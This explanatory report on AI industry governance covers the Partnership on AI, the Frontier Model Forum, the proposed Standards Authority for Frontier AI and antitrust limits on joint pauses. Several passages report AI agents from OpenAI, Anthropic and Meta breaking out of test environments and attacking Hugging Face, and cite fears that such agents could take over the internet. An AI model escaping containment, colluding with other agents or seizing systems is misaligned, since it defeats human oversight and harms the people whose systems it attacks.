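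But AlphaFold did not conflict with Google's main business. It brought the company prestige and helped lead to Isomorphic Labs, a company that uses AI to discover drugs. Gebru's paper, by contrast, criticised a technology Google wanted to use in its products. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that a rich parent company can support long-term science, but it is little help in judging whether the parent will tolerate research that threatens its income.

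Google's money does not protect DeepMind from competition either. When Kavukcuoglu took over, he told staff that his main focus was the plan for Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and that they had to work with "absolute intention and velocity". Dean left Google at the same time to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation for scientific research. He told The New York Times that the new company might make decisions not purely in its financial interest, and suggested that he would have more freedom to do so outside a listed company. Google will invest in Discovery Loop and provide it with cloud computing, so Dean will still depend partly on the company he left.

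## Multi-stakeholder partnerships: the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI, which Google helped to found in 2016, is a separate charity, and people from nonprofit organisations hold half the seats on its board. Google therefore could not dissolve it as it had dissolved its own advisory council after nine days. Google could do that because it had created the council and chosen all eight members.

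Like any multi-stakeholder partnership, the Partnership on AI can only give non-binding guidance. Suppose a city's supermarkets, doctors and parents' groups form a partnership to deal with sugary food. They can share what they know and recommend that shops keep sweets away from the tills. The public will probably trust this advice more than advice from the supermarkets alone, because doctors and parents helped to write it. But if one chain ignores the recommendation, the other members can't fine it. They could expel it, but it would carry on selling sweets, and they would lose the member whose conduct they most wanted to change.

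The Partnership on AI can bring rivals and their critics together, draft guidance and lend it legitimacy, but it can't bind anyone. Its *Tenets* commit members only to "endeavor to uphold" its principles.

### The founders and the board

On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google with DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that would do research, recommend best practices and publish its work under an open licence. Each company would contribute money and research. The partnership did not intend to lobby governments, according to the press release reproduced in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016). Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's director of machine learning, gave both a commercial and a public reason for the partnership, which he expected to help "improve customer trust and benefit society" (Fortune, 2016).

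Apple joined the partnership as a founding member in January 2017, and six directors from outside the founding companies joined its board at the same time. TechNewsWorld's *Apple Formally Joins High-Powered AI Partnership* lists the six, including Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union, Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation and Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI.

Counting directors by sector can misjudge their independence. Amodei counted towards the independent half of the board because OpenAI was a nonprofit, but OpenAI was building the same technology as Google and competing with DeepMind for staff. Foundations have interests too, since they may also fund the Partnership. The MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* records a grant of $750,000 in 2025. But foundations don't sell AI, so their interests are less likely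 to keep them from giving frank advice to companies that do.

The directors approve the Partnership's overall research strategy but don't decide what its projects conclude. The Partnership on AI says this holds even when a recommendation would hurt the founders' profits. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't stop directors from influencing which subjects get a project. They also decide on every application to join. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft chaired the board from 2017 to 2023, and Jerremy Holland of Apple chaired it in 2025, so the companies have held the chair for most of the Partnership's history.

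### Who pays

The founding companies initially funded the Partnership with multi-year grants. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* compiles the figures from the Partnership's tax filings.

| Year | Income | Spending | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $7.5 million | $0.8 million | +$6.6 million | $6.6 million |
| 2018 | $10.2 million | $3.0 million | +$7.3 million | $13.9 million |
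| 2019 | $6.1 million | $7.2 million | −$1.1 million | $12.8 million |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | $8.5 million | −$0.8 million | $12.0 million |
| 2021 | $6.0 million | $8.5 million | −$2.5 million | $9.6 million |
| 2022 | $6.6 million | $8.0 million | −$1.4 million | $8.1 million |
| 2023 | $6.5 million | $8.0 million | −$1.5 million | $6.6 million |
| 2024 | $9.0 million | $8.4 million | +$0.7 million | $7.2 million |

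The Partnership ran a deficit for five years in a row, and its net assets fell by more than half. Contributions then grew by 43% in 2024, to $8.4 million. The Partnership on AI's *Form 990* (2026), its tax return for 2024, reports $6.4 million in programme spending.

These figures combine gifts from companies with grants from foundations. In its *Annual Report 2025*, the Partnership on AI puts the corporate share of its revenue at 53% and the philanthropic share at 47%. If its income was about the same as in 2024, companies gave roughly $4.8 million. By a rough count, 25 of the 141 partners listed in the report are companies, so the average gift would have been about $190,000. Companies make up less than a fifth of the partners but hold half the board seats and provide just over half the money.

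Each member company makes a charitable contribution every year. The Partnership treats its primary corporate funding as general operating support, so donors can't tie it to a particular project. For example, a company that sells software for screening job applicants can't use its contribution to buy a favourable study of such software, and it can't punish an unfavourable one without withdrawing support from the Partnership's other work.

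If every company stopped giving and the Partnership on AI kept spending as it did in 2024, its net assets would cover the gap for about 21 months. The staff therefore have a reason to avoid offending several large donors at once, although there is no public evidence that they have changed a finding to please one. The Partnership can also accept corporate money for a named purpose. In December 2024, it and Microsoft launched a fund to support a new group of AI experts, according to the Partnership's *Workstream* of announcements.

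### Risk scores in American courts

The Partnership published its first research report in April 2019, on tools that help American judges decide whether to detain people before trial. These tools compare facts about a defendant with past cases and produce a score, often from 1 to 10. California had passed a law, Senate Bill 10, that would abolish cash bail and require courts to use them.

The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* sets out ten minimum requirements and explains each one. The Partnership's staff wrote it with suggestions or text from 30 to 40 partner organisations. The first requirement is that the data must measure what the tool is supposed to predict. A tool trained on arrest records predicts arrests, which are a poor measure of crime because American police never hear of about half of violent crimes. High accuracy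 can also mislead a judge. If 1% of defendants would commit a violent crime, a tool that clears everybody is 99% accurate but useless, because it identifies none of them.

The Partnership on AI's accompanying press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), advised governments either to stop using the tools for decisions to incarcerate or to meet the requirements through future standards. This was a compromise. VentureBeat reported that some partners thought no tool could ever escape the bias in past data, while others thought a tool could do better than biased judges.

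Even Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that had helped to develop and spread risk assessment tools, agreed with the report's principles within days, in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). Agreeing with principles is much easier than withdrawing a tool, however, and Arnold Ventures continued to defend risk assessment as fairer than existing bail practices.

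There is little sign that the report changed what courts or governments did. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group in the partnership, knew of no American jurisdiction close to meeting the ten requirements. California's law was already on hold when the report appeared, because the bail industry had paid for a campaign to force a referendum on it. Voters rejected the law in November 2020. That year the federal Bureau of Prisons used an algorithm to help decide which prisoners to release early during the pandemic.

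The report also placed very few demands on the companies that finance the Partnership. It assigned the duties to courts, legislators and specialised toolmakers, and named no companies. VentureBeat noted that facial recognition software from Microsoft and Amazon had been attracting more headlines. Alice Xiang, who worked on the report, said that the Partnership had chosen criminal justice because people's liberty was at stake. That is a good reason, but a report on facial recognition would have been a better test of the Partnership's independence.

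### Guidance for AI companies

The Partnership's later work is aimed more directly at its own members. In its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), chief executive Rebecca Finlay describes academic, civil society and industry partners developing guidance together, including on how to label AI-generated media and release powerful models safely.

The guidance on media dates from February 2023. It covers images, sound and video that AI has made or altered, with separate recommendations for the companies that build the tools, the people who create media with them and the platforms that distribute the results. Under the guidance, all three should be open about what is synthetic. Each supporting organisation also publishes a case study on how it has applied the guidance. Eighteen had done so by the end of 2025, and the final round of case studies came from Google and two civil society groups, Meedan and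 Code for Africa.

These case studies are better evidence than anything that followed the 2019 report, because each ties a named organisation to a specific practice. If a platform says it labels every AI-generated video whose file contains a hidden marker, a journalist can upload ten such videos and count the labels. But the supporters choose and write up their own examples. Some may have planned the same labels before the framework existed, since they were also under pressure from voters, advertisers and legislators. The case studies therefore show that companies were willing to describe their practices publicly, but not that the framework caused those practices.

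In October 2023 the Partnership published guidance on deploying foundation models, the large general models that other companies build products on. It recommends more precautions for more capable models, and the precautions also depend on how openly a developer releases a model. For example, a developer that sells access over the internet can cut off a customer who misuses the model, but it can't take back a model that anyone can download. In 2025 the Partnership published a follow-up progress report on how developers document the effects of their models after release.

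NIST, the American standards agency, cited that progress report in one of its own. The Partnership also lists the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among its policy work. The code helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding, so a recommendation included in the code would have much more force than the Partnership could give it. However, hundreds of organisations took part in drafting the code, and the Partnership's effect on it is hard to judge.

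This work departs somewhat from the founders' statement that they did not intend to lobby. The Partnership's first executive director, Lyons (2018), had already testified to a congressional committee within two years of the announcement. But testifying and advising on a code are not necessarily lobbying in the legal sense, and non-binding guidance probably does the most good when someone with real power adopts it.

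### Two members that left

Access Now, an international group that defends human rights online, resigned from the Partnership on 13 October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, it wrote that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. Access Now had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a complete ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership would never support one.

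Access Now may have expected more than a partnership can give. It joined hoping to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms", but the Partnership cannot enforce anything. Its complaint about influence is more serious, because influence is what a partnership without legal powers is supposed to have.

Terah Lyons replied that changing an industry takes time, and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. Her examples, reported by VentureBeat (2020), included Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake-detection competition that the Partnership oversaw, though taking part in a competition requires very little from a large company. She also said that the Partnership's work on fairness had influenced how companies dealt with the problem internally, but she declined to name them, so outsiders can't check this.

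The Partnership had published educational material on facial recognition without taking a position on its use. Lyons said that it decided case by case where it could have the most impact. Her explanation may be sincere, but the Partnership's members were divided. Amazon and Microsoft sold facial recognition, while the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation campaigned for bans. A body that looks for consensus between such members will find it very hard to oppose the product, even if no company pressures the staff.

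Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of facial recognition to American police in June 2020, during huge protests over racial justice. The timing makes public anger a more likely cause than two years of meetings. The case suggests that campaigners could get more from these companies by acting outside the Partnership, although information they gained as members may have helped them.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, also left in 2020. It had been the Partnership on AI's first Chinese member, and its withdrawal left the group without a Chinese presence, according to *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*. Both Access Now and Baidu could leave without anyone's permission. Access Now's resignation damaged the Partnership's claim to speak for civil society, and Baidu's withdrawal reduced the number of powerful developers that its guidance might reach.

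Civil society is still represented in the Partnership on AI. Of the 22 new partners it announced in 2017, 14 were nonprofits and eight were companies. Eleven of the nonprofits were still on its list for 2025, but only two of the companies, Intel and Sony. The nonprofits no longer on the list include Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and Amnesty International is no longer on it either. Their reasons may have nothing to do with Access Now's, but the Partnership has lost several of the groups most likely to criticise its corporate members in public.

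### The charge of ethics washing

Ethics washing means showing concern about ethics to look responsible while carrying on as before. The term is modelled on greenwashing, the same accusation against polluters. Applied to the Partnership, the charge is that a company gets its name beside the ACLU's and UNICEF's without having to do anything differently.

The price of membership supports the charge. An average gift of about $190,000 is small for Microsoft or Google, and even a company with no interest in ethics might pay that to improve its reputation. A company can also benefit from a strict report without having agreed to any of it. The Partnership publishes its members' names but, as VentureBeat reported in 2020, rarely discloses which of them worked on a particular paper. It also warned readers not to take the 2019 report as the view of any specific member.

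The Partnership responds partly by pointing to its equal board, its unearmarked funding and the rule that directors stay out of projects, and it describes itself as independent of any single partner. In October 2025 it added the SAIGE Council, a standing group of outside researchers, to advise it on the rigour and independence of its work. These measures should make it difficult for a company to rewrite a finding. But critics who complain of ethics washing mostly worry that companies will ignore the findings, which greater independence does not prevent.

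Lyons's request for patience is a more direct reply, and it was reasonable in 2020, but by 2026 the Partnership had been running programmes for about eight years. Its best evidence of influence is now the 18 case studies. They are more than Access Now found, but they depend on what the supporters chose to report.

The charge goes too far if it implies that only the companies benefit. Access Now acknowledged that it had learned from its peers, and smaller groups may get to question engineers they would otherwise never meet. The Partnership does harm if companies cite it as a reason to avoid regulation, but it may be worth having if its drafts help officials write better rules, even when members ignore those drafts. It could weaken the charge considerably by publishing a yearly table of which members follow which recommendations, even if members remained free to refuse them.

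### Partners and money in 2026

In October 2025 the Partnership on AI reported more than 140 partner organisations in 17 countries, up from just over 80 in 2019. The newcomers included South Korea's AI safety institute and Concordia AI, a safety group with offices in Beijing and Singapore. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are partners. Anthropic, another leading frontier developer, is not on the 2025 list, although its chief executive, Amodei, was one of the Partnership's first directors. The Partnership's guidance would therefore not reach Anthropic even if every member followed it.

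The Partnership announced its European Steering Committee, its first regional body, in December 2025. The committee advises on strategy and works on subjects such as the EU's code of practice, outside audits and AI companions. The Partnership says the committee's 18 members include people from Google DeepMind, Amazon and OpenAI, as well as critics of the industry such as the Future of Life Institute. One member, Peter Van Dyck of the law firm A&O Shearman, said the benefit of joining was "a seat at the table where global AI norms are shaped", which he called critical for advising clients. His firm's interest is legitimate, but it shows that companies may join to influence the rules as well as to follow them.

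New philanthropic money has made the Partnership slightly less dependent on companies. In May 2026 the Partnership on AI (2026) announced a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, a group of foundations that plans to spend $500 million over five years. The grant equals about 6% of the Partnership's 2024 spending. It adds few new sources of funding, because the foundations behind it include MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar, which are themselves partners.

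The Partnership has also turned to companies that mainly buy AI, and launched a programme for them in April 2025. It set up an Enterprise AI Steering Committee and planned a forum with the bank JPMorganChase ahead of an international summit in India in February 2026. Its partners include Mastercard and the IKEA retailer Ingka Group. These companies could give the Partnership's guidance some of the force it lacks. A bank that spends $100 million a year on AI models could refuse to renew a contract until the developer documents how its model fails, and the developer would have a strong reason to comply. This would work only if the bank wrote the guidance into its contracts and was willing to turn down the best model on the market if the developer refused.

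## Industry bodies and self-regulation: the Frontier Model Forum and the planned standards authority

A company may agree with all of a partnership's recommendations and still ignore them, because a developer that delays a model for more testing can lose customers to one that doesn't. Industry bodies could help if they changed what each member expects to gain or lose by going first.

### Why a company may not delay alone

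Suppose companies A and B each have a new model ready and could spend another three months testing it. If both release now, each sells $6 billion worth in those months. If only one does, it sells $9 billion worth and the other sells $1 billion. If both wait, each sells $5 billion worth of its older models.

An untested model also has a 10% chance of causing an accident that would cost each company $20 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, whichever company was to blame. Each untested release therefore costs each company $2 billion on average. For simplicity, suppose tested models are safe.

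| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A earns $5 billion, B earns $5 billion | A loses $1 billion, B earns $7 billion |
| A releases now | A earns $7 billion, B loses $1 billion | A earns $2 billion, B earns $2 billion |

A does better by releasing, whatever B does. If B waits, A earns $7 billion by releasing instead of $5 billion by waiting. If B releases, A earns $2 billion by releasing instead of losing $1 billion by waiting. B is in the same position, so both release and earn $2 billion each, although each would have earned $5 billion if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a paper by the philosopher Amanda Askell and others that describes the race to cut corners on AI safety in much the same way.

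Now suppose both companies have signed a rule with a $4 billion fine for releasing an untested model. If inspectors catch 90% of early releases, the expected fine is $3.6 billion, and each company does better by waiting, whatever the other does. If they catch only 40%, the expected fine is $1.6 billion, and releasing early is again more profitable.

Sharing information is sometimes enough to make companies wait without any rule. If the companies pooled their test results and found that the chance of an accident was really 30%, each untested release would cost each of them $6 billion, and both would wait. At 15%, both would still release. Sharing information therefore helps most with dangers that threaten the companies themselves, and much less with harm to everyone else, which the table leaves out.

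Real companies don't always behave like A and B. OpenAI shelved an upgrade in 2026 without waiting for its rivals to do the same, though the model often ignored instructions and would have been hard to sell anyway. Companies have been less willing to stop for longer. Felstead recalls that no laboratory paused in 2023 when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called for a six-month pause, though tens of thousands of people signed its letter.

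Industry bodies differ in how much they can do about this. An association lets its members exchange information and agree on advice, while a self-regulatory organisation sets rules for its members and can punish those who break them. For example, an association of bakers might warn its members about contaminated flour, but a self-regulatory organisation could also inspect the bakeries and fine any that kept using the flour.

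### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its first executive director, Chris Meserole, came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and has had only a small staff.

In October 2023 the Forum and several philanthropic donors announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. It gives grants to outside researchers, for example to develop better tests for dangerous capabilities. The sum was small for Google and Microsoft even in 2023. Anthropic was far smaller then, but in the second quarter of 2026 it earned that much about every two hours.

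The Forum's information-sharing agreement, which all members had signed by March 2025, is probably more useful. It covers flaws in models and their safeguards, threats from people who want to misuse the models, and worrying new capabilities. If one company discovers a trick that makes its chatbot answer questions about nerve agents, it can warn the others before someone tries the same trick on their models. Each company has a good reason to take part, since a warning from another member may save it from an embarrassing accident.

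The Forum also publishes reports and short briefs on subjects such as testing a model's knowledge of biology and writing a company safety framework. These may help newer developers, and they give members a common vocabulary. But the Forum can't require a member to run a test, publish the results or delay a release, and it has no power over companies that don't join.

The attack on Hugging Face showed that Forum membership guarantees little. OpenAI was a founding member, and the sharing agreement was more than a year old when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. Anthropic and Meta, whose models caused similar incidents, were also members. It is unclear whether any of the three companies had warned the others about what its own agents were doing.

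### Hassabis's proposal and Amodei's essay

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a stronger body on 14 July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that makes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Its members fund it through fees, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

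Under Demis Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first share their models with the new body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted the body to start work before the end of the year. If it found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

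Hassabis expected most of the money to come from the industry, because the body would need first-rate engineers and enough computing power for large tests. He is probably right that this would be expensive, but industry funding would make the body dependent on the companies it was supposed to restrain.

Other executives supported the idea, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman (Fortune, 2026). The leaders of the other two big laboratories wanted different arrangements, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model, as the aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries as well as companies. Of the three proposals, Amodei's would bind the companies soonest, and Hassabis's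 would be the easiest to start without a new law.

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry also had to slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a devoted collective. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet.

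By pacing, Amodei means that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
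3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the second step needs an industry body. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, gives an example of what the companies might agree to. A model that can break into software on its own at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer trained it further. The companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, or how far they let AI improve AI.

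The third step could begin with a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei considers a "speed limit" on self-improving AI much harder to achieve. He compares it with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side with a deterrent.

Amodei doesn't think the companies should have paused in 2023. He argues that models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, whereas an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. This is plausible, since researchers can hardly study how agents conspire before agents can do it. But it is also a convenient position for his company, which spent the three years since catching up and then taking the lead.

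The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes this objection more bluntly, arguing that such limits would benefit Anthropic and other established companies at the expense of new ones. A limit on everyone's progress does tend to preserve the leaders' position, which is a good reason not to let the leading companies write the limits by themselves. Amodei himself says that regulation covering every American frontier developer would work best. He could still be right about the danger, since a danger can be real even when warning about it is profitable.

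### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

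李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of that report, describes what the Authority would do:

- support tests by outsiders before a developer releases a model
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how laboratories should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors

The founders had not decided whether the Authority would also test models itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the working group doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models.

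Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out how the Authority would enforce anything. The plan also left undecided who could join and which models would count as frontier models. If the Authority can only publish standards and certify auditors, it will be closer to the Frontier Model Forum than to FINRA. 李 cites someone who had been involved with the Forum and doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, since companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding one.

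People discussed as possible leaders of the authority included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who had advised the Biden administration. Possible scientific advisers included Paul Christiano, who also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He has the expertise, but he would be helping to set standards for OpenAI, which the foundation controls and partly owns.

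By early December 2026 there was no reliable report that the Authority had started work. An aggregator website claimed that it had launched in early October, but no established news outlet is known to have confirmed this. On 4 December Hassabis backed a set of AI principles that King Charles III presented at Buckingham Palace, with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft attending. Under the principles, developers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that they aren't meant to shape future regulation.

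### Meta and the White House

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination. Meta argued that each developer should take responsibility for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). One argument for this approach is that if every developer follows the same standard, any gap in it will affect every model. Smaller companies also fear that the largest ones will write rules only they can afford to follow. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

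But individual responsibility leaves companies A and B in the same position as before. It also means that companies that do cooperate lose more by delaying, because customers can go to a third company that has agreed to nothing. Three members who wait three months for test results would give Meta three months to win their customers. Meta did sign the White House's voluntary AI accord, whose signatories met officials on 3 December, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports.

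The three companies originally wanted federal oversight. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write that within days of Hassabis's proposal, the White House was reportedly reviewing a FINRA-style plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Officials later drafted an executive order, but it stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed new rules. According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

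In late November the administration still favoured voluntary, industry-led safeguards. Tam reports in *United States* that several bipartisan bills would require audits, incident reports and tests before release, but Congress had not passed any of them.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

The example of A and B also helps explain why competition lawyers are suspicious of such plans. Both companies would earn more if they both held back a product, and companies that agree to do this to earn more are a cartel. A court has to distinguish that kind of agreement from one made for safety.

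The main American law is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against the harm to competition, but they treat a few kinds as automatically illegal, including bare agreements between competitors to limit output. If a judge put a joint pause in this group, the companies' safety reasons would probably not make it legal.

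Safety benefits might not save the agreement even if the judge did weigh benefits and harms. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering could endanger the public. The court rejected the defence. As Felstead explains, the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition leads to better results, so courts seem unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for one industry.

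He illustrates the problem with a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and tells the other developers, who stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. Letting each company decide for itself whether to stop carries little legal risk, but gives the companies little reason to expect the others to stop. A contract with notices, inspections and penalties would make the scheme more likely to work, but it is evidence of an unlawful agreement. In a third version, each company signs separately with a common auditor, which would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

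Companies that lose such a case may have to pay three times the damage they caused. Even if the federal government promised not to sue, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs still could. The risk also affects more modest cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the laboratories that working together on safety could attract the attention of competition authorities, and cites a request from Anthropic for guidance on what laboratories may do. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead argued that the uncertainty is greater when companies need access to each other's unreleased models and confidential research.

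Critics think the companies exaggerate the problem competition law poses. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call their request for an exemption a ruse. Altman has also undermined the request by saying that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption before acting on safety. He is right about most of what the Authority is supposed to do. A common form for reporting incidents doesn't keep any product off the market, and no law forces a company to release a model it considers dangerous. Competition law is a serious obstacle mainly to the joint slowdown in Amodei's second step.

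In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, most experts opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Guidance could come fairly quickly, since the two federal competition authorities have already opened an inquiry into how competitors may collaborate. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, because companies that stop work when the law requires it are not conspiring.

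Government supervision can also provide legal protection, a neglected advantage of the FINRA model. In 1975 the Supreme Court decided that the New York Stock Exchange could let its members fix their commissions, because Congress had put the SEC in charge of supervising those commissions. Without that supervision, the arrangement would have been ordinary price-fixing. If the founders of the Standards Authority went ahead without federal oversight, they would give up the protection that might have made a binding agreement lawful.

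### Lessons from chemicals, nuclear power and stockbroking

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and American chemical companies feared strict new laws. Their trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, but in its first decade the programme had no compulsory outside inspections and no real penalties for members that fell behind.

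Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme worked in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the government's register of toxic emissions to follow thousands of chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They compared each plant's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with those expected from a plant of its size and line of business. Companies in the programme improved more slowly than those outside it.

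Companies chose whether to belong, so the study can't prove that Responsible Care slowed their progress. But it gives no sign that the programme helped, and King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Two 2013 studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants, but that they had considerably fewer accidents. An explosion hurts the company that owns the plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. Members seem to have followed the advice that was in their own interest, and one would expect the same of the Frontier Model Forum.

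American nuclear operators regulated themselves more effectively. After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania in March 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations later that year. Every operator belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other operators inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The chief executives learn each other's grades, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell by more than three-quarters between 1980 and the mid-1990s, partly because the government tightened its own rules in the same years.

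Joseph Rees, a political scientist, explained this success in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Another serious accident at any plant could have ended nuclear power across the country, so each operator had a strong interest in how the others ran their plants. Even so, the Institute criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. Its criticism helped to force out the company's senior executives only after the government closed the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

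FINRA has more legal power than either body. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to belong to it by law, so expulsion can put them out of business. It can also fine firms and ban individuals from the industry. But in 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private organisation probably can't hold such power without government supervision. Even with its powers, FINRA can miss serious misconduct. It and its predecessor never discovered the multibillion-dollar fraud of Bernard Madoff, who had held senior posts in the predecessor, although they regularly examined his brokerage.

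| Body | Can a company stay outside? | Who checks the members? | Penalties | Regulator behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Yes | Mostly the members themselves | None of substance | None for its codes |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Not in practice | Inspectors, some from other operators | Bad grades, dearer insurance | Can close a plant |
| FINRA | Generally not | Its own examiners | Fines, bans, expulsion | Supervises it and reviews its decisions |
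| Frontier Model Forum | Yes | Nobody | None | None |
| Planned Standards Authority | Apparently | Undecided, perhaps certified auditors | Not set out | None |

The two bodies that worked reasonably well had real inspections, penalties that members wanted to avoid, and a regulator that could step in if the body failed. The Standards Authority might get real inspections through its auditors, but it would have no regulator to step in unless Congress or the White House changed course.

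AI companies also have less reason than the nuclear operators to police each other. Most electricity companies had regional monopolies in the 1980s, so an operator could shut a reactor for repairs without losing customers to another operator. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. Amodei wants every developer to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it, which is close to what Rees described, but nuclear operators had much more to fear from each other's mistakes after Three Mile Island. The attack doesn't seem to have put customers or investors off the AI industry, since Anthropic's revenue rose in the following months and its share sale in November set a record.

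The founders could still copy one of the nuclear industry's penalties, higher insurance premiums after a bad audit, without a new law. Each insurer would set its own price, and the developers would not have agreed to hold anything back. But a $50 million surcharge would mean little to a company with Anthropic's revenue, so insurers would have to charge far more, or refuse cover, to make it worth delaying a model that earns billions.

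## What makes a research body independent

An insurer can raise a developer's premium after a bad audit only if the auditor was able to find the fault and free to report it. Four questions help to judge how free an auditor or researcher is:

- Who pays them?
- Who gives them access to the models they study?
- Who can stop them from publishing?
- Where did their staff work before, and where might they work next?

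The answers can differ a lot for the same body. Suppose a city pays an inspector to check restaurants, and she takes no money from the owners. Her salary is independent of the restaurants, but little else about her work is. She can enter a kitchen only with the owner's permission, she has to show him her report before it is published, and she hopes to manage a restaurant herself one day.

### Five institutes compared

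This report has not yet described two of the five institutes in the table. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded in 2021 after leaving Google, studies the harm AI does now, especially to people with little power.

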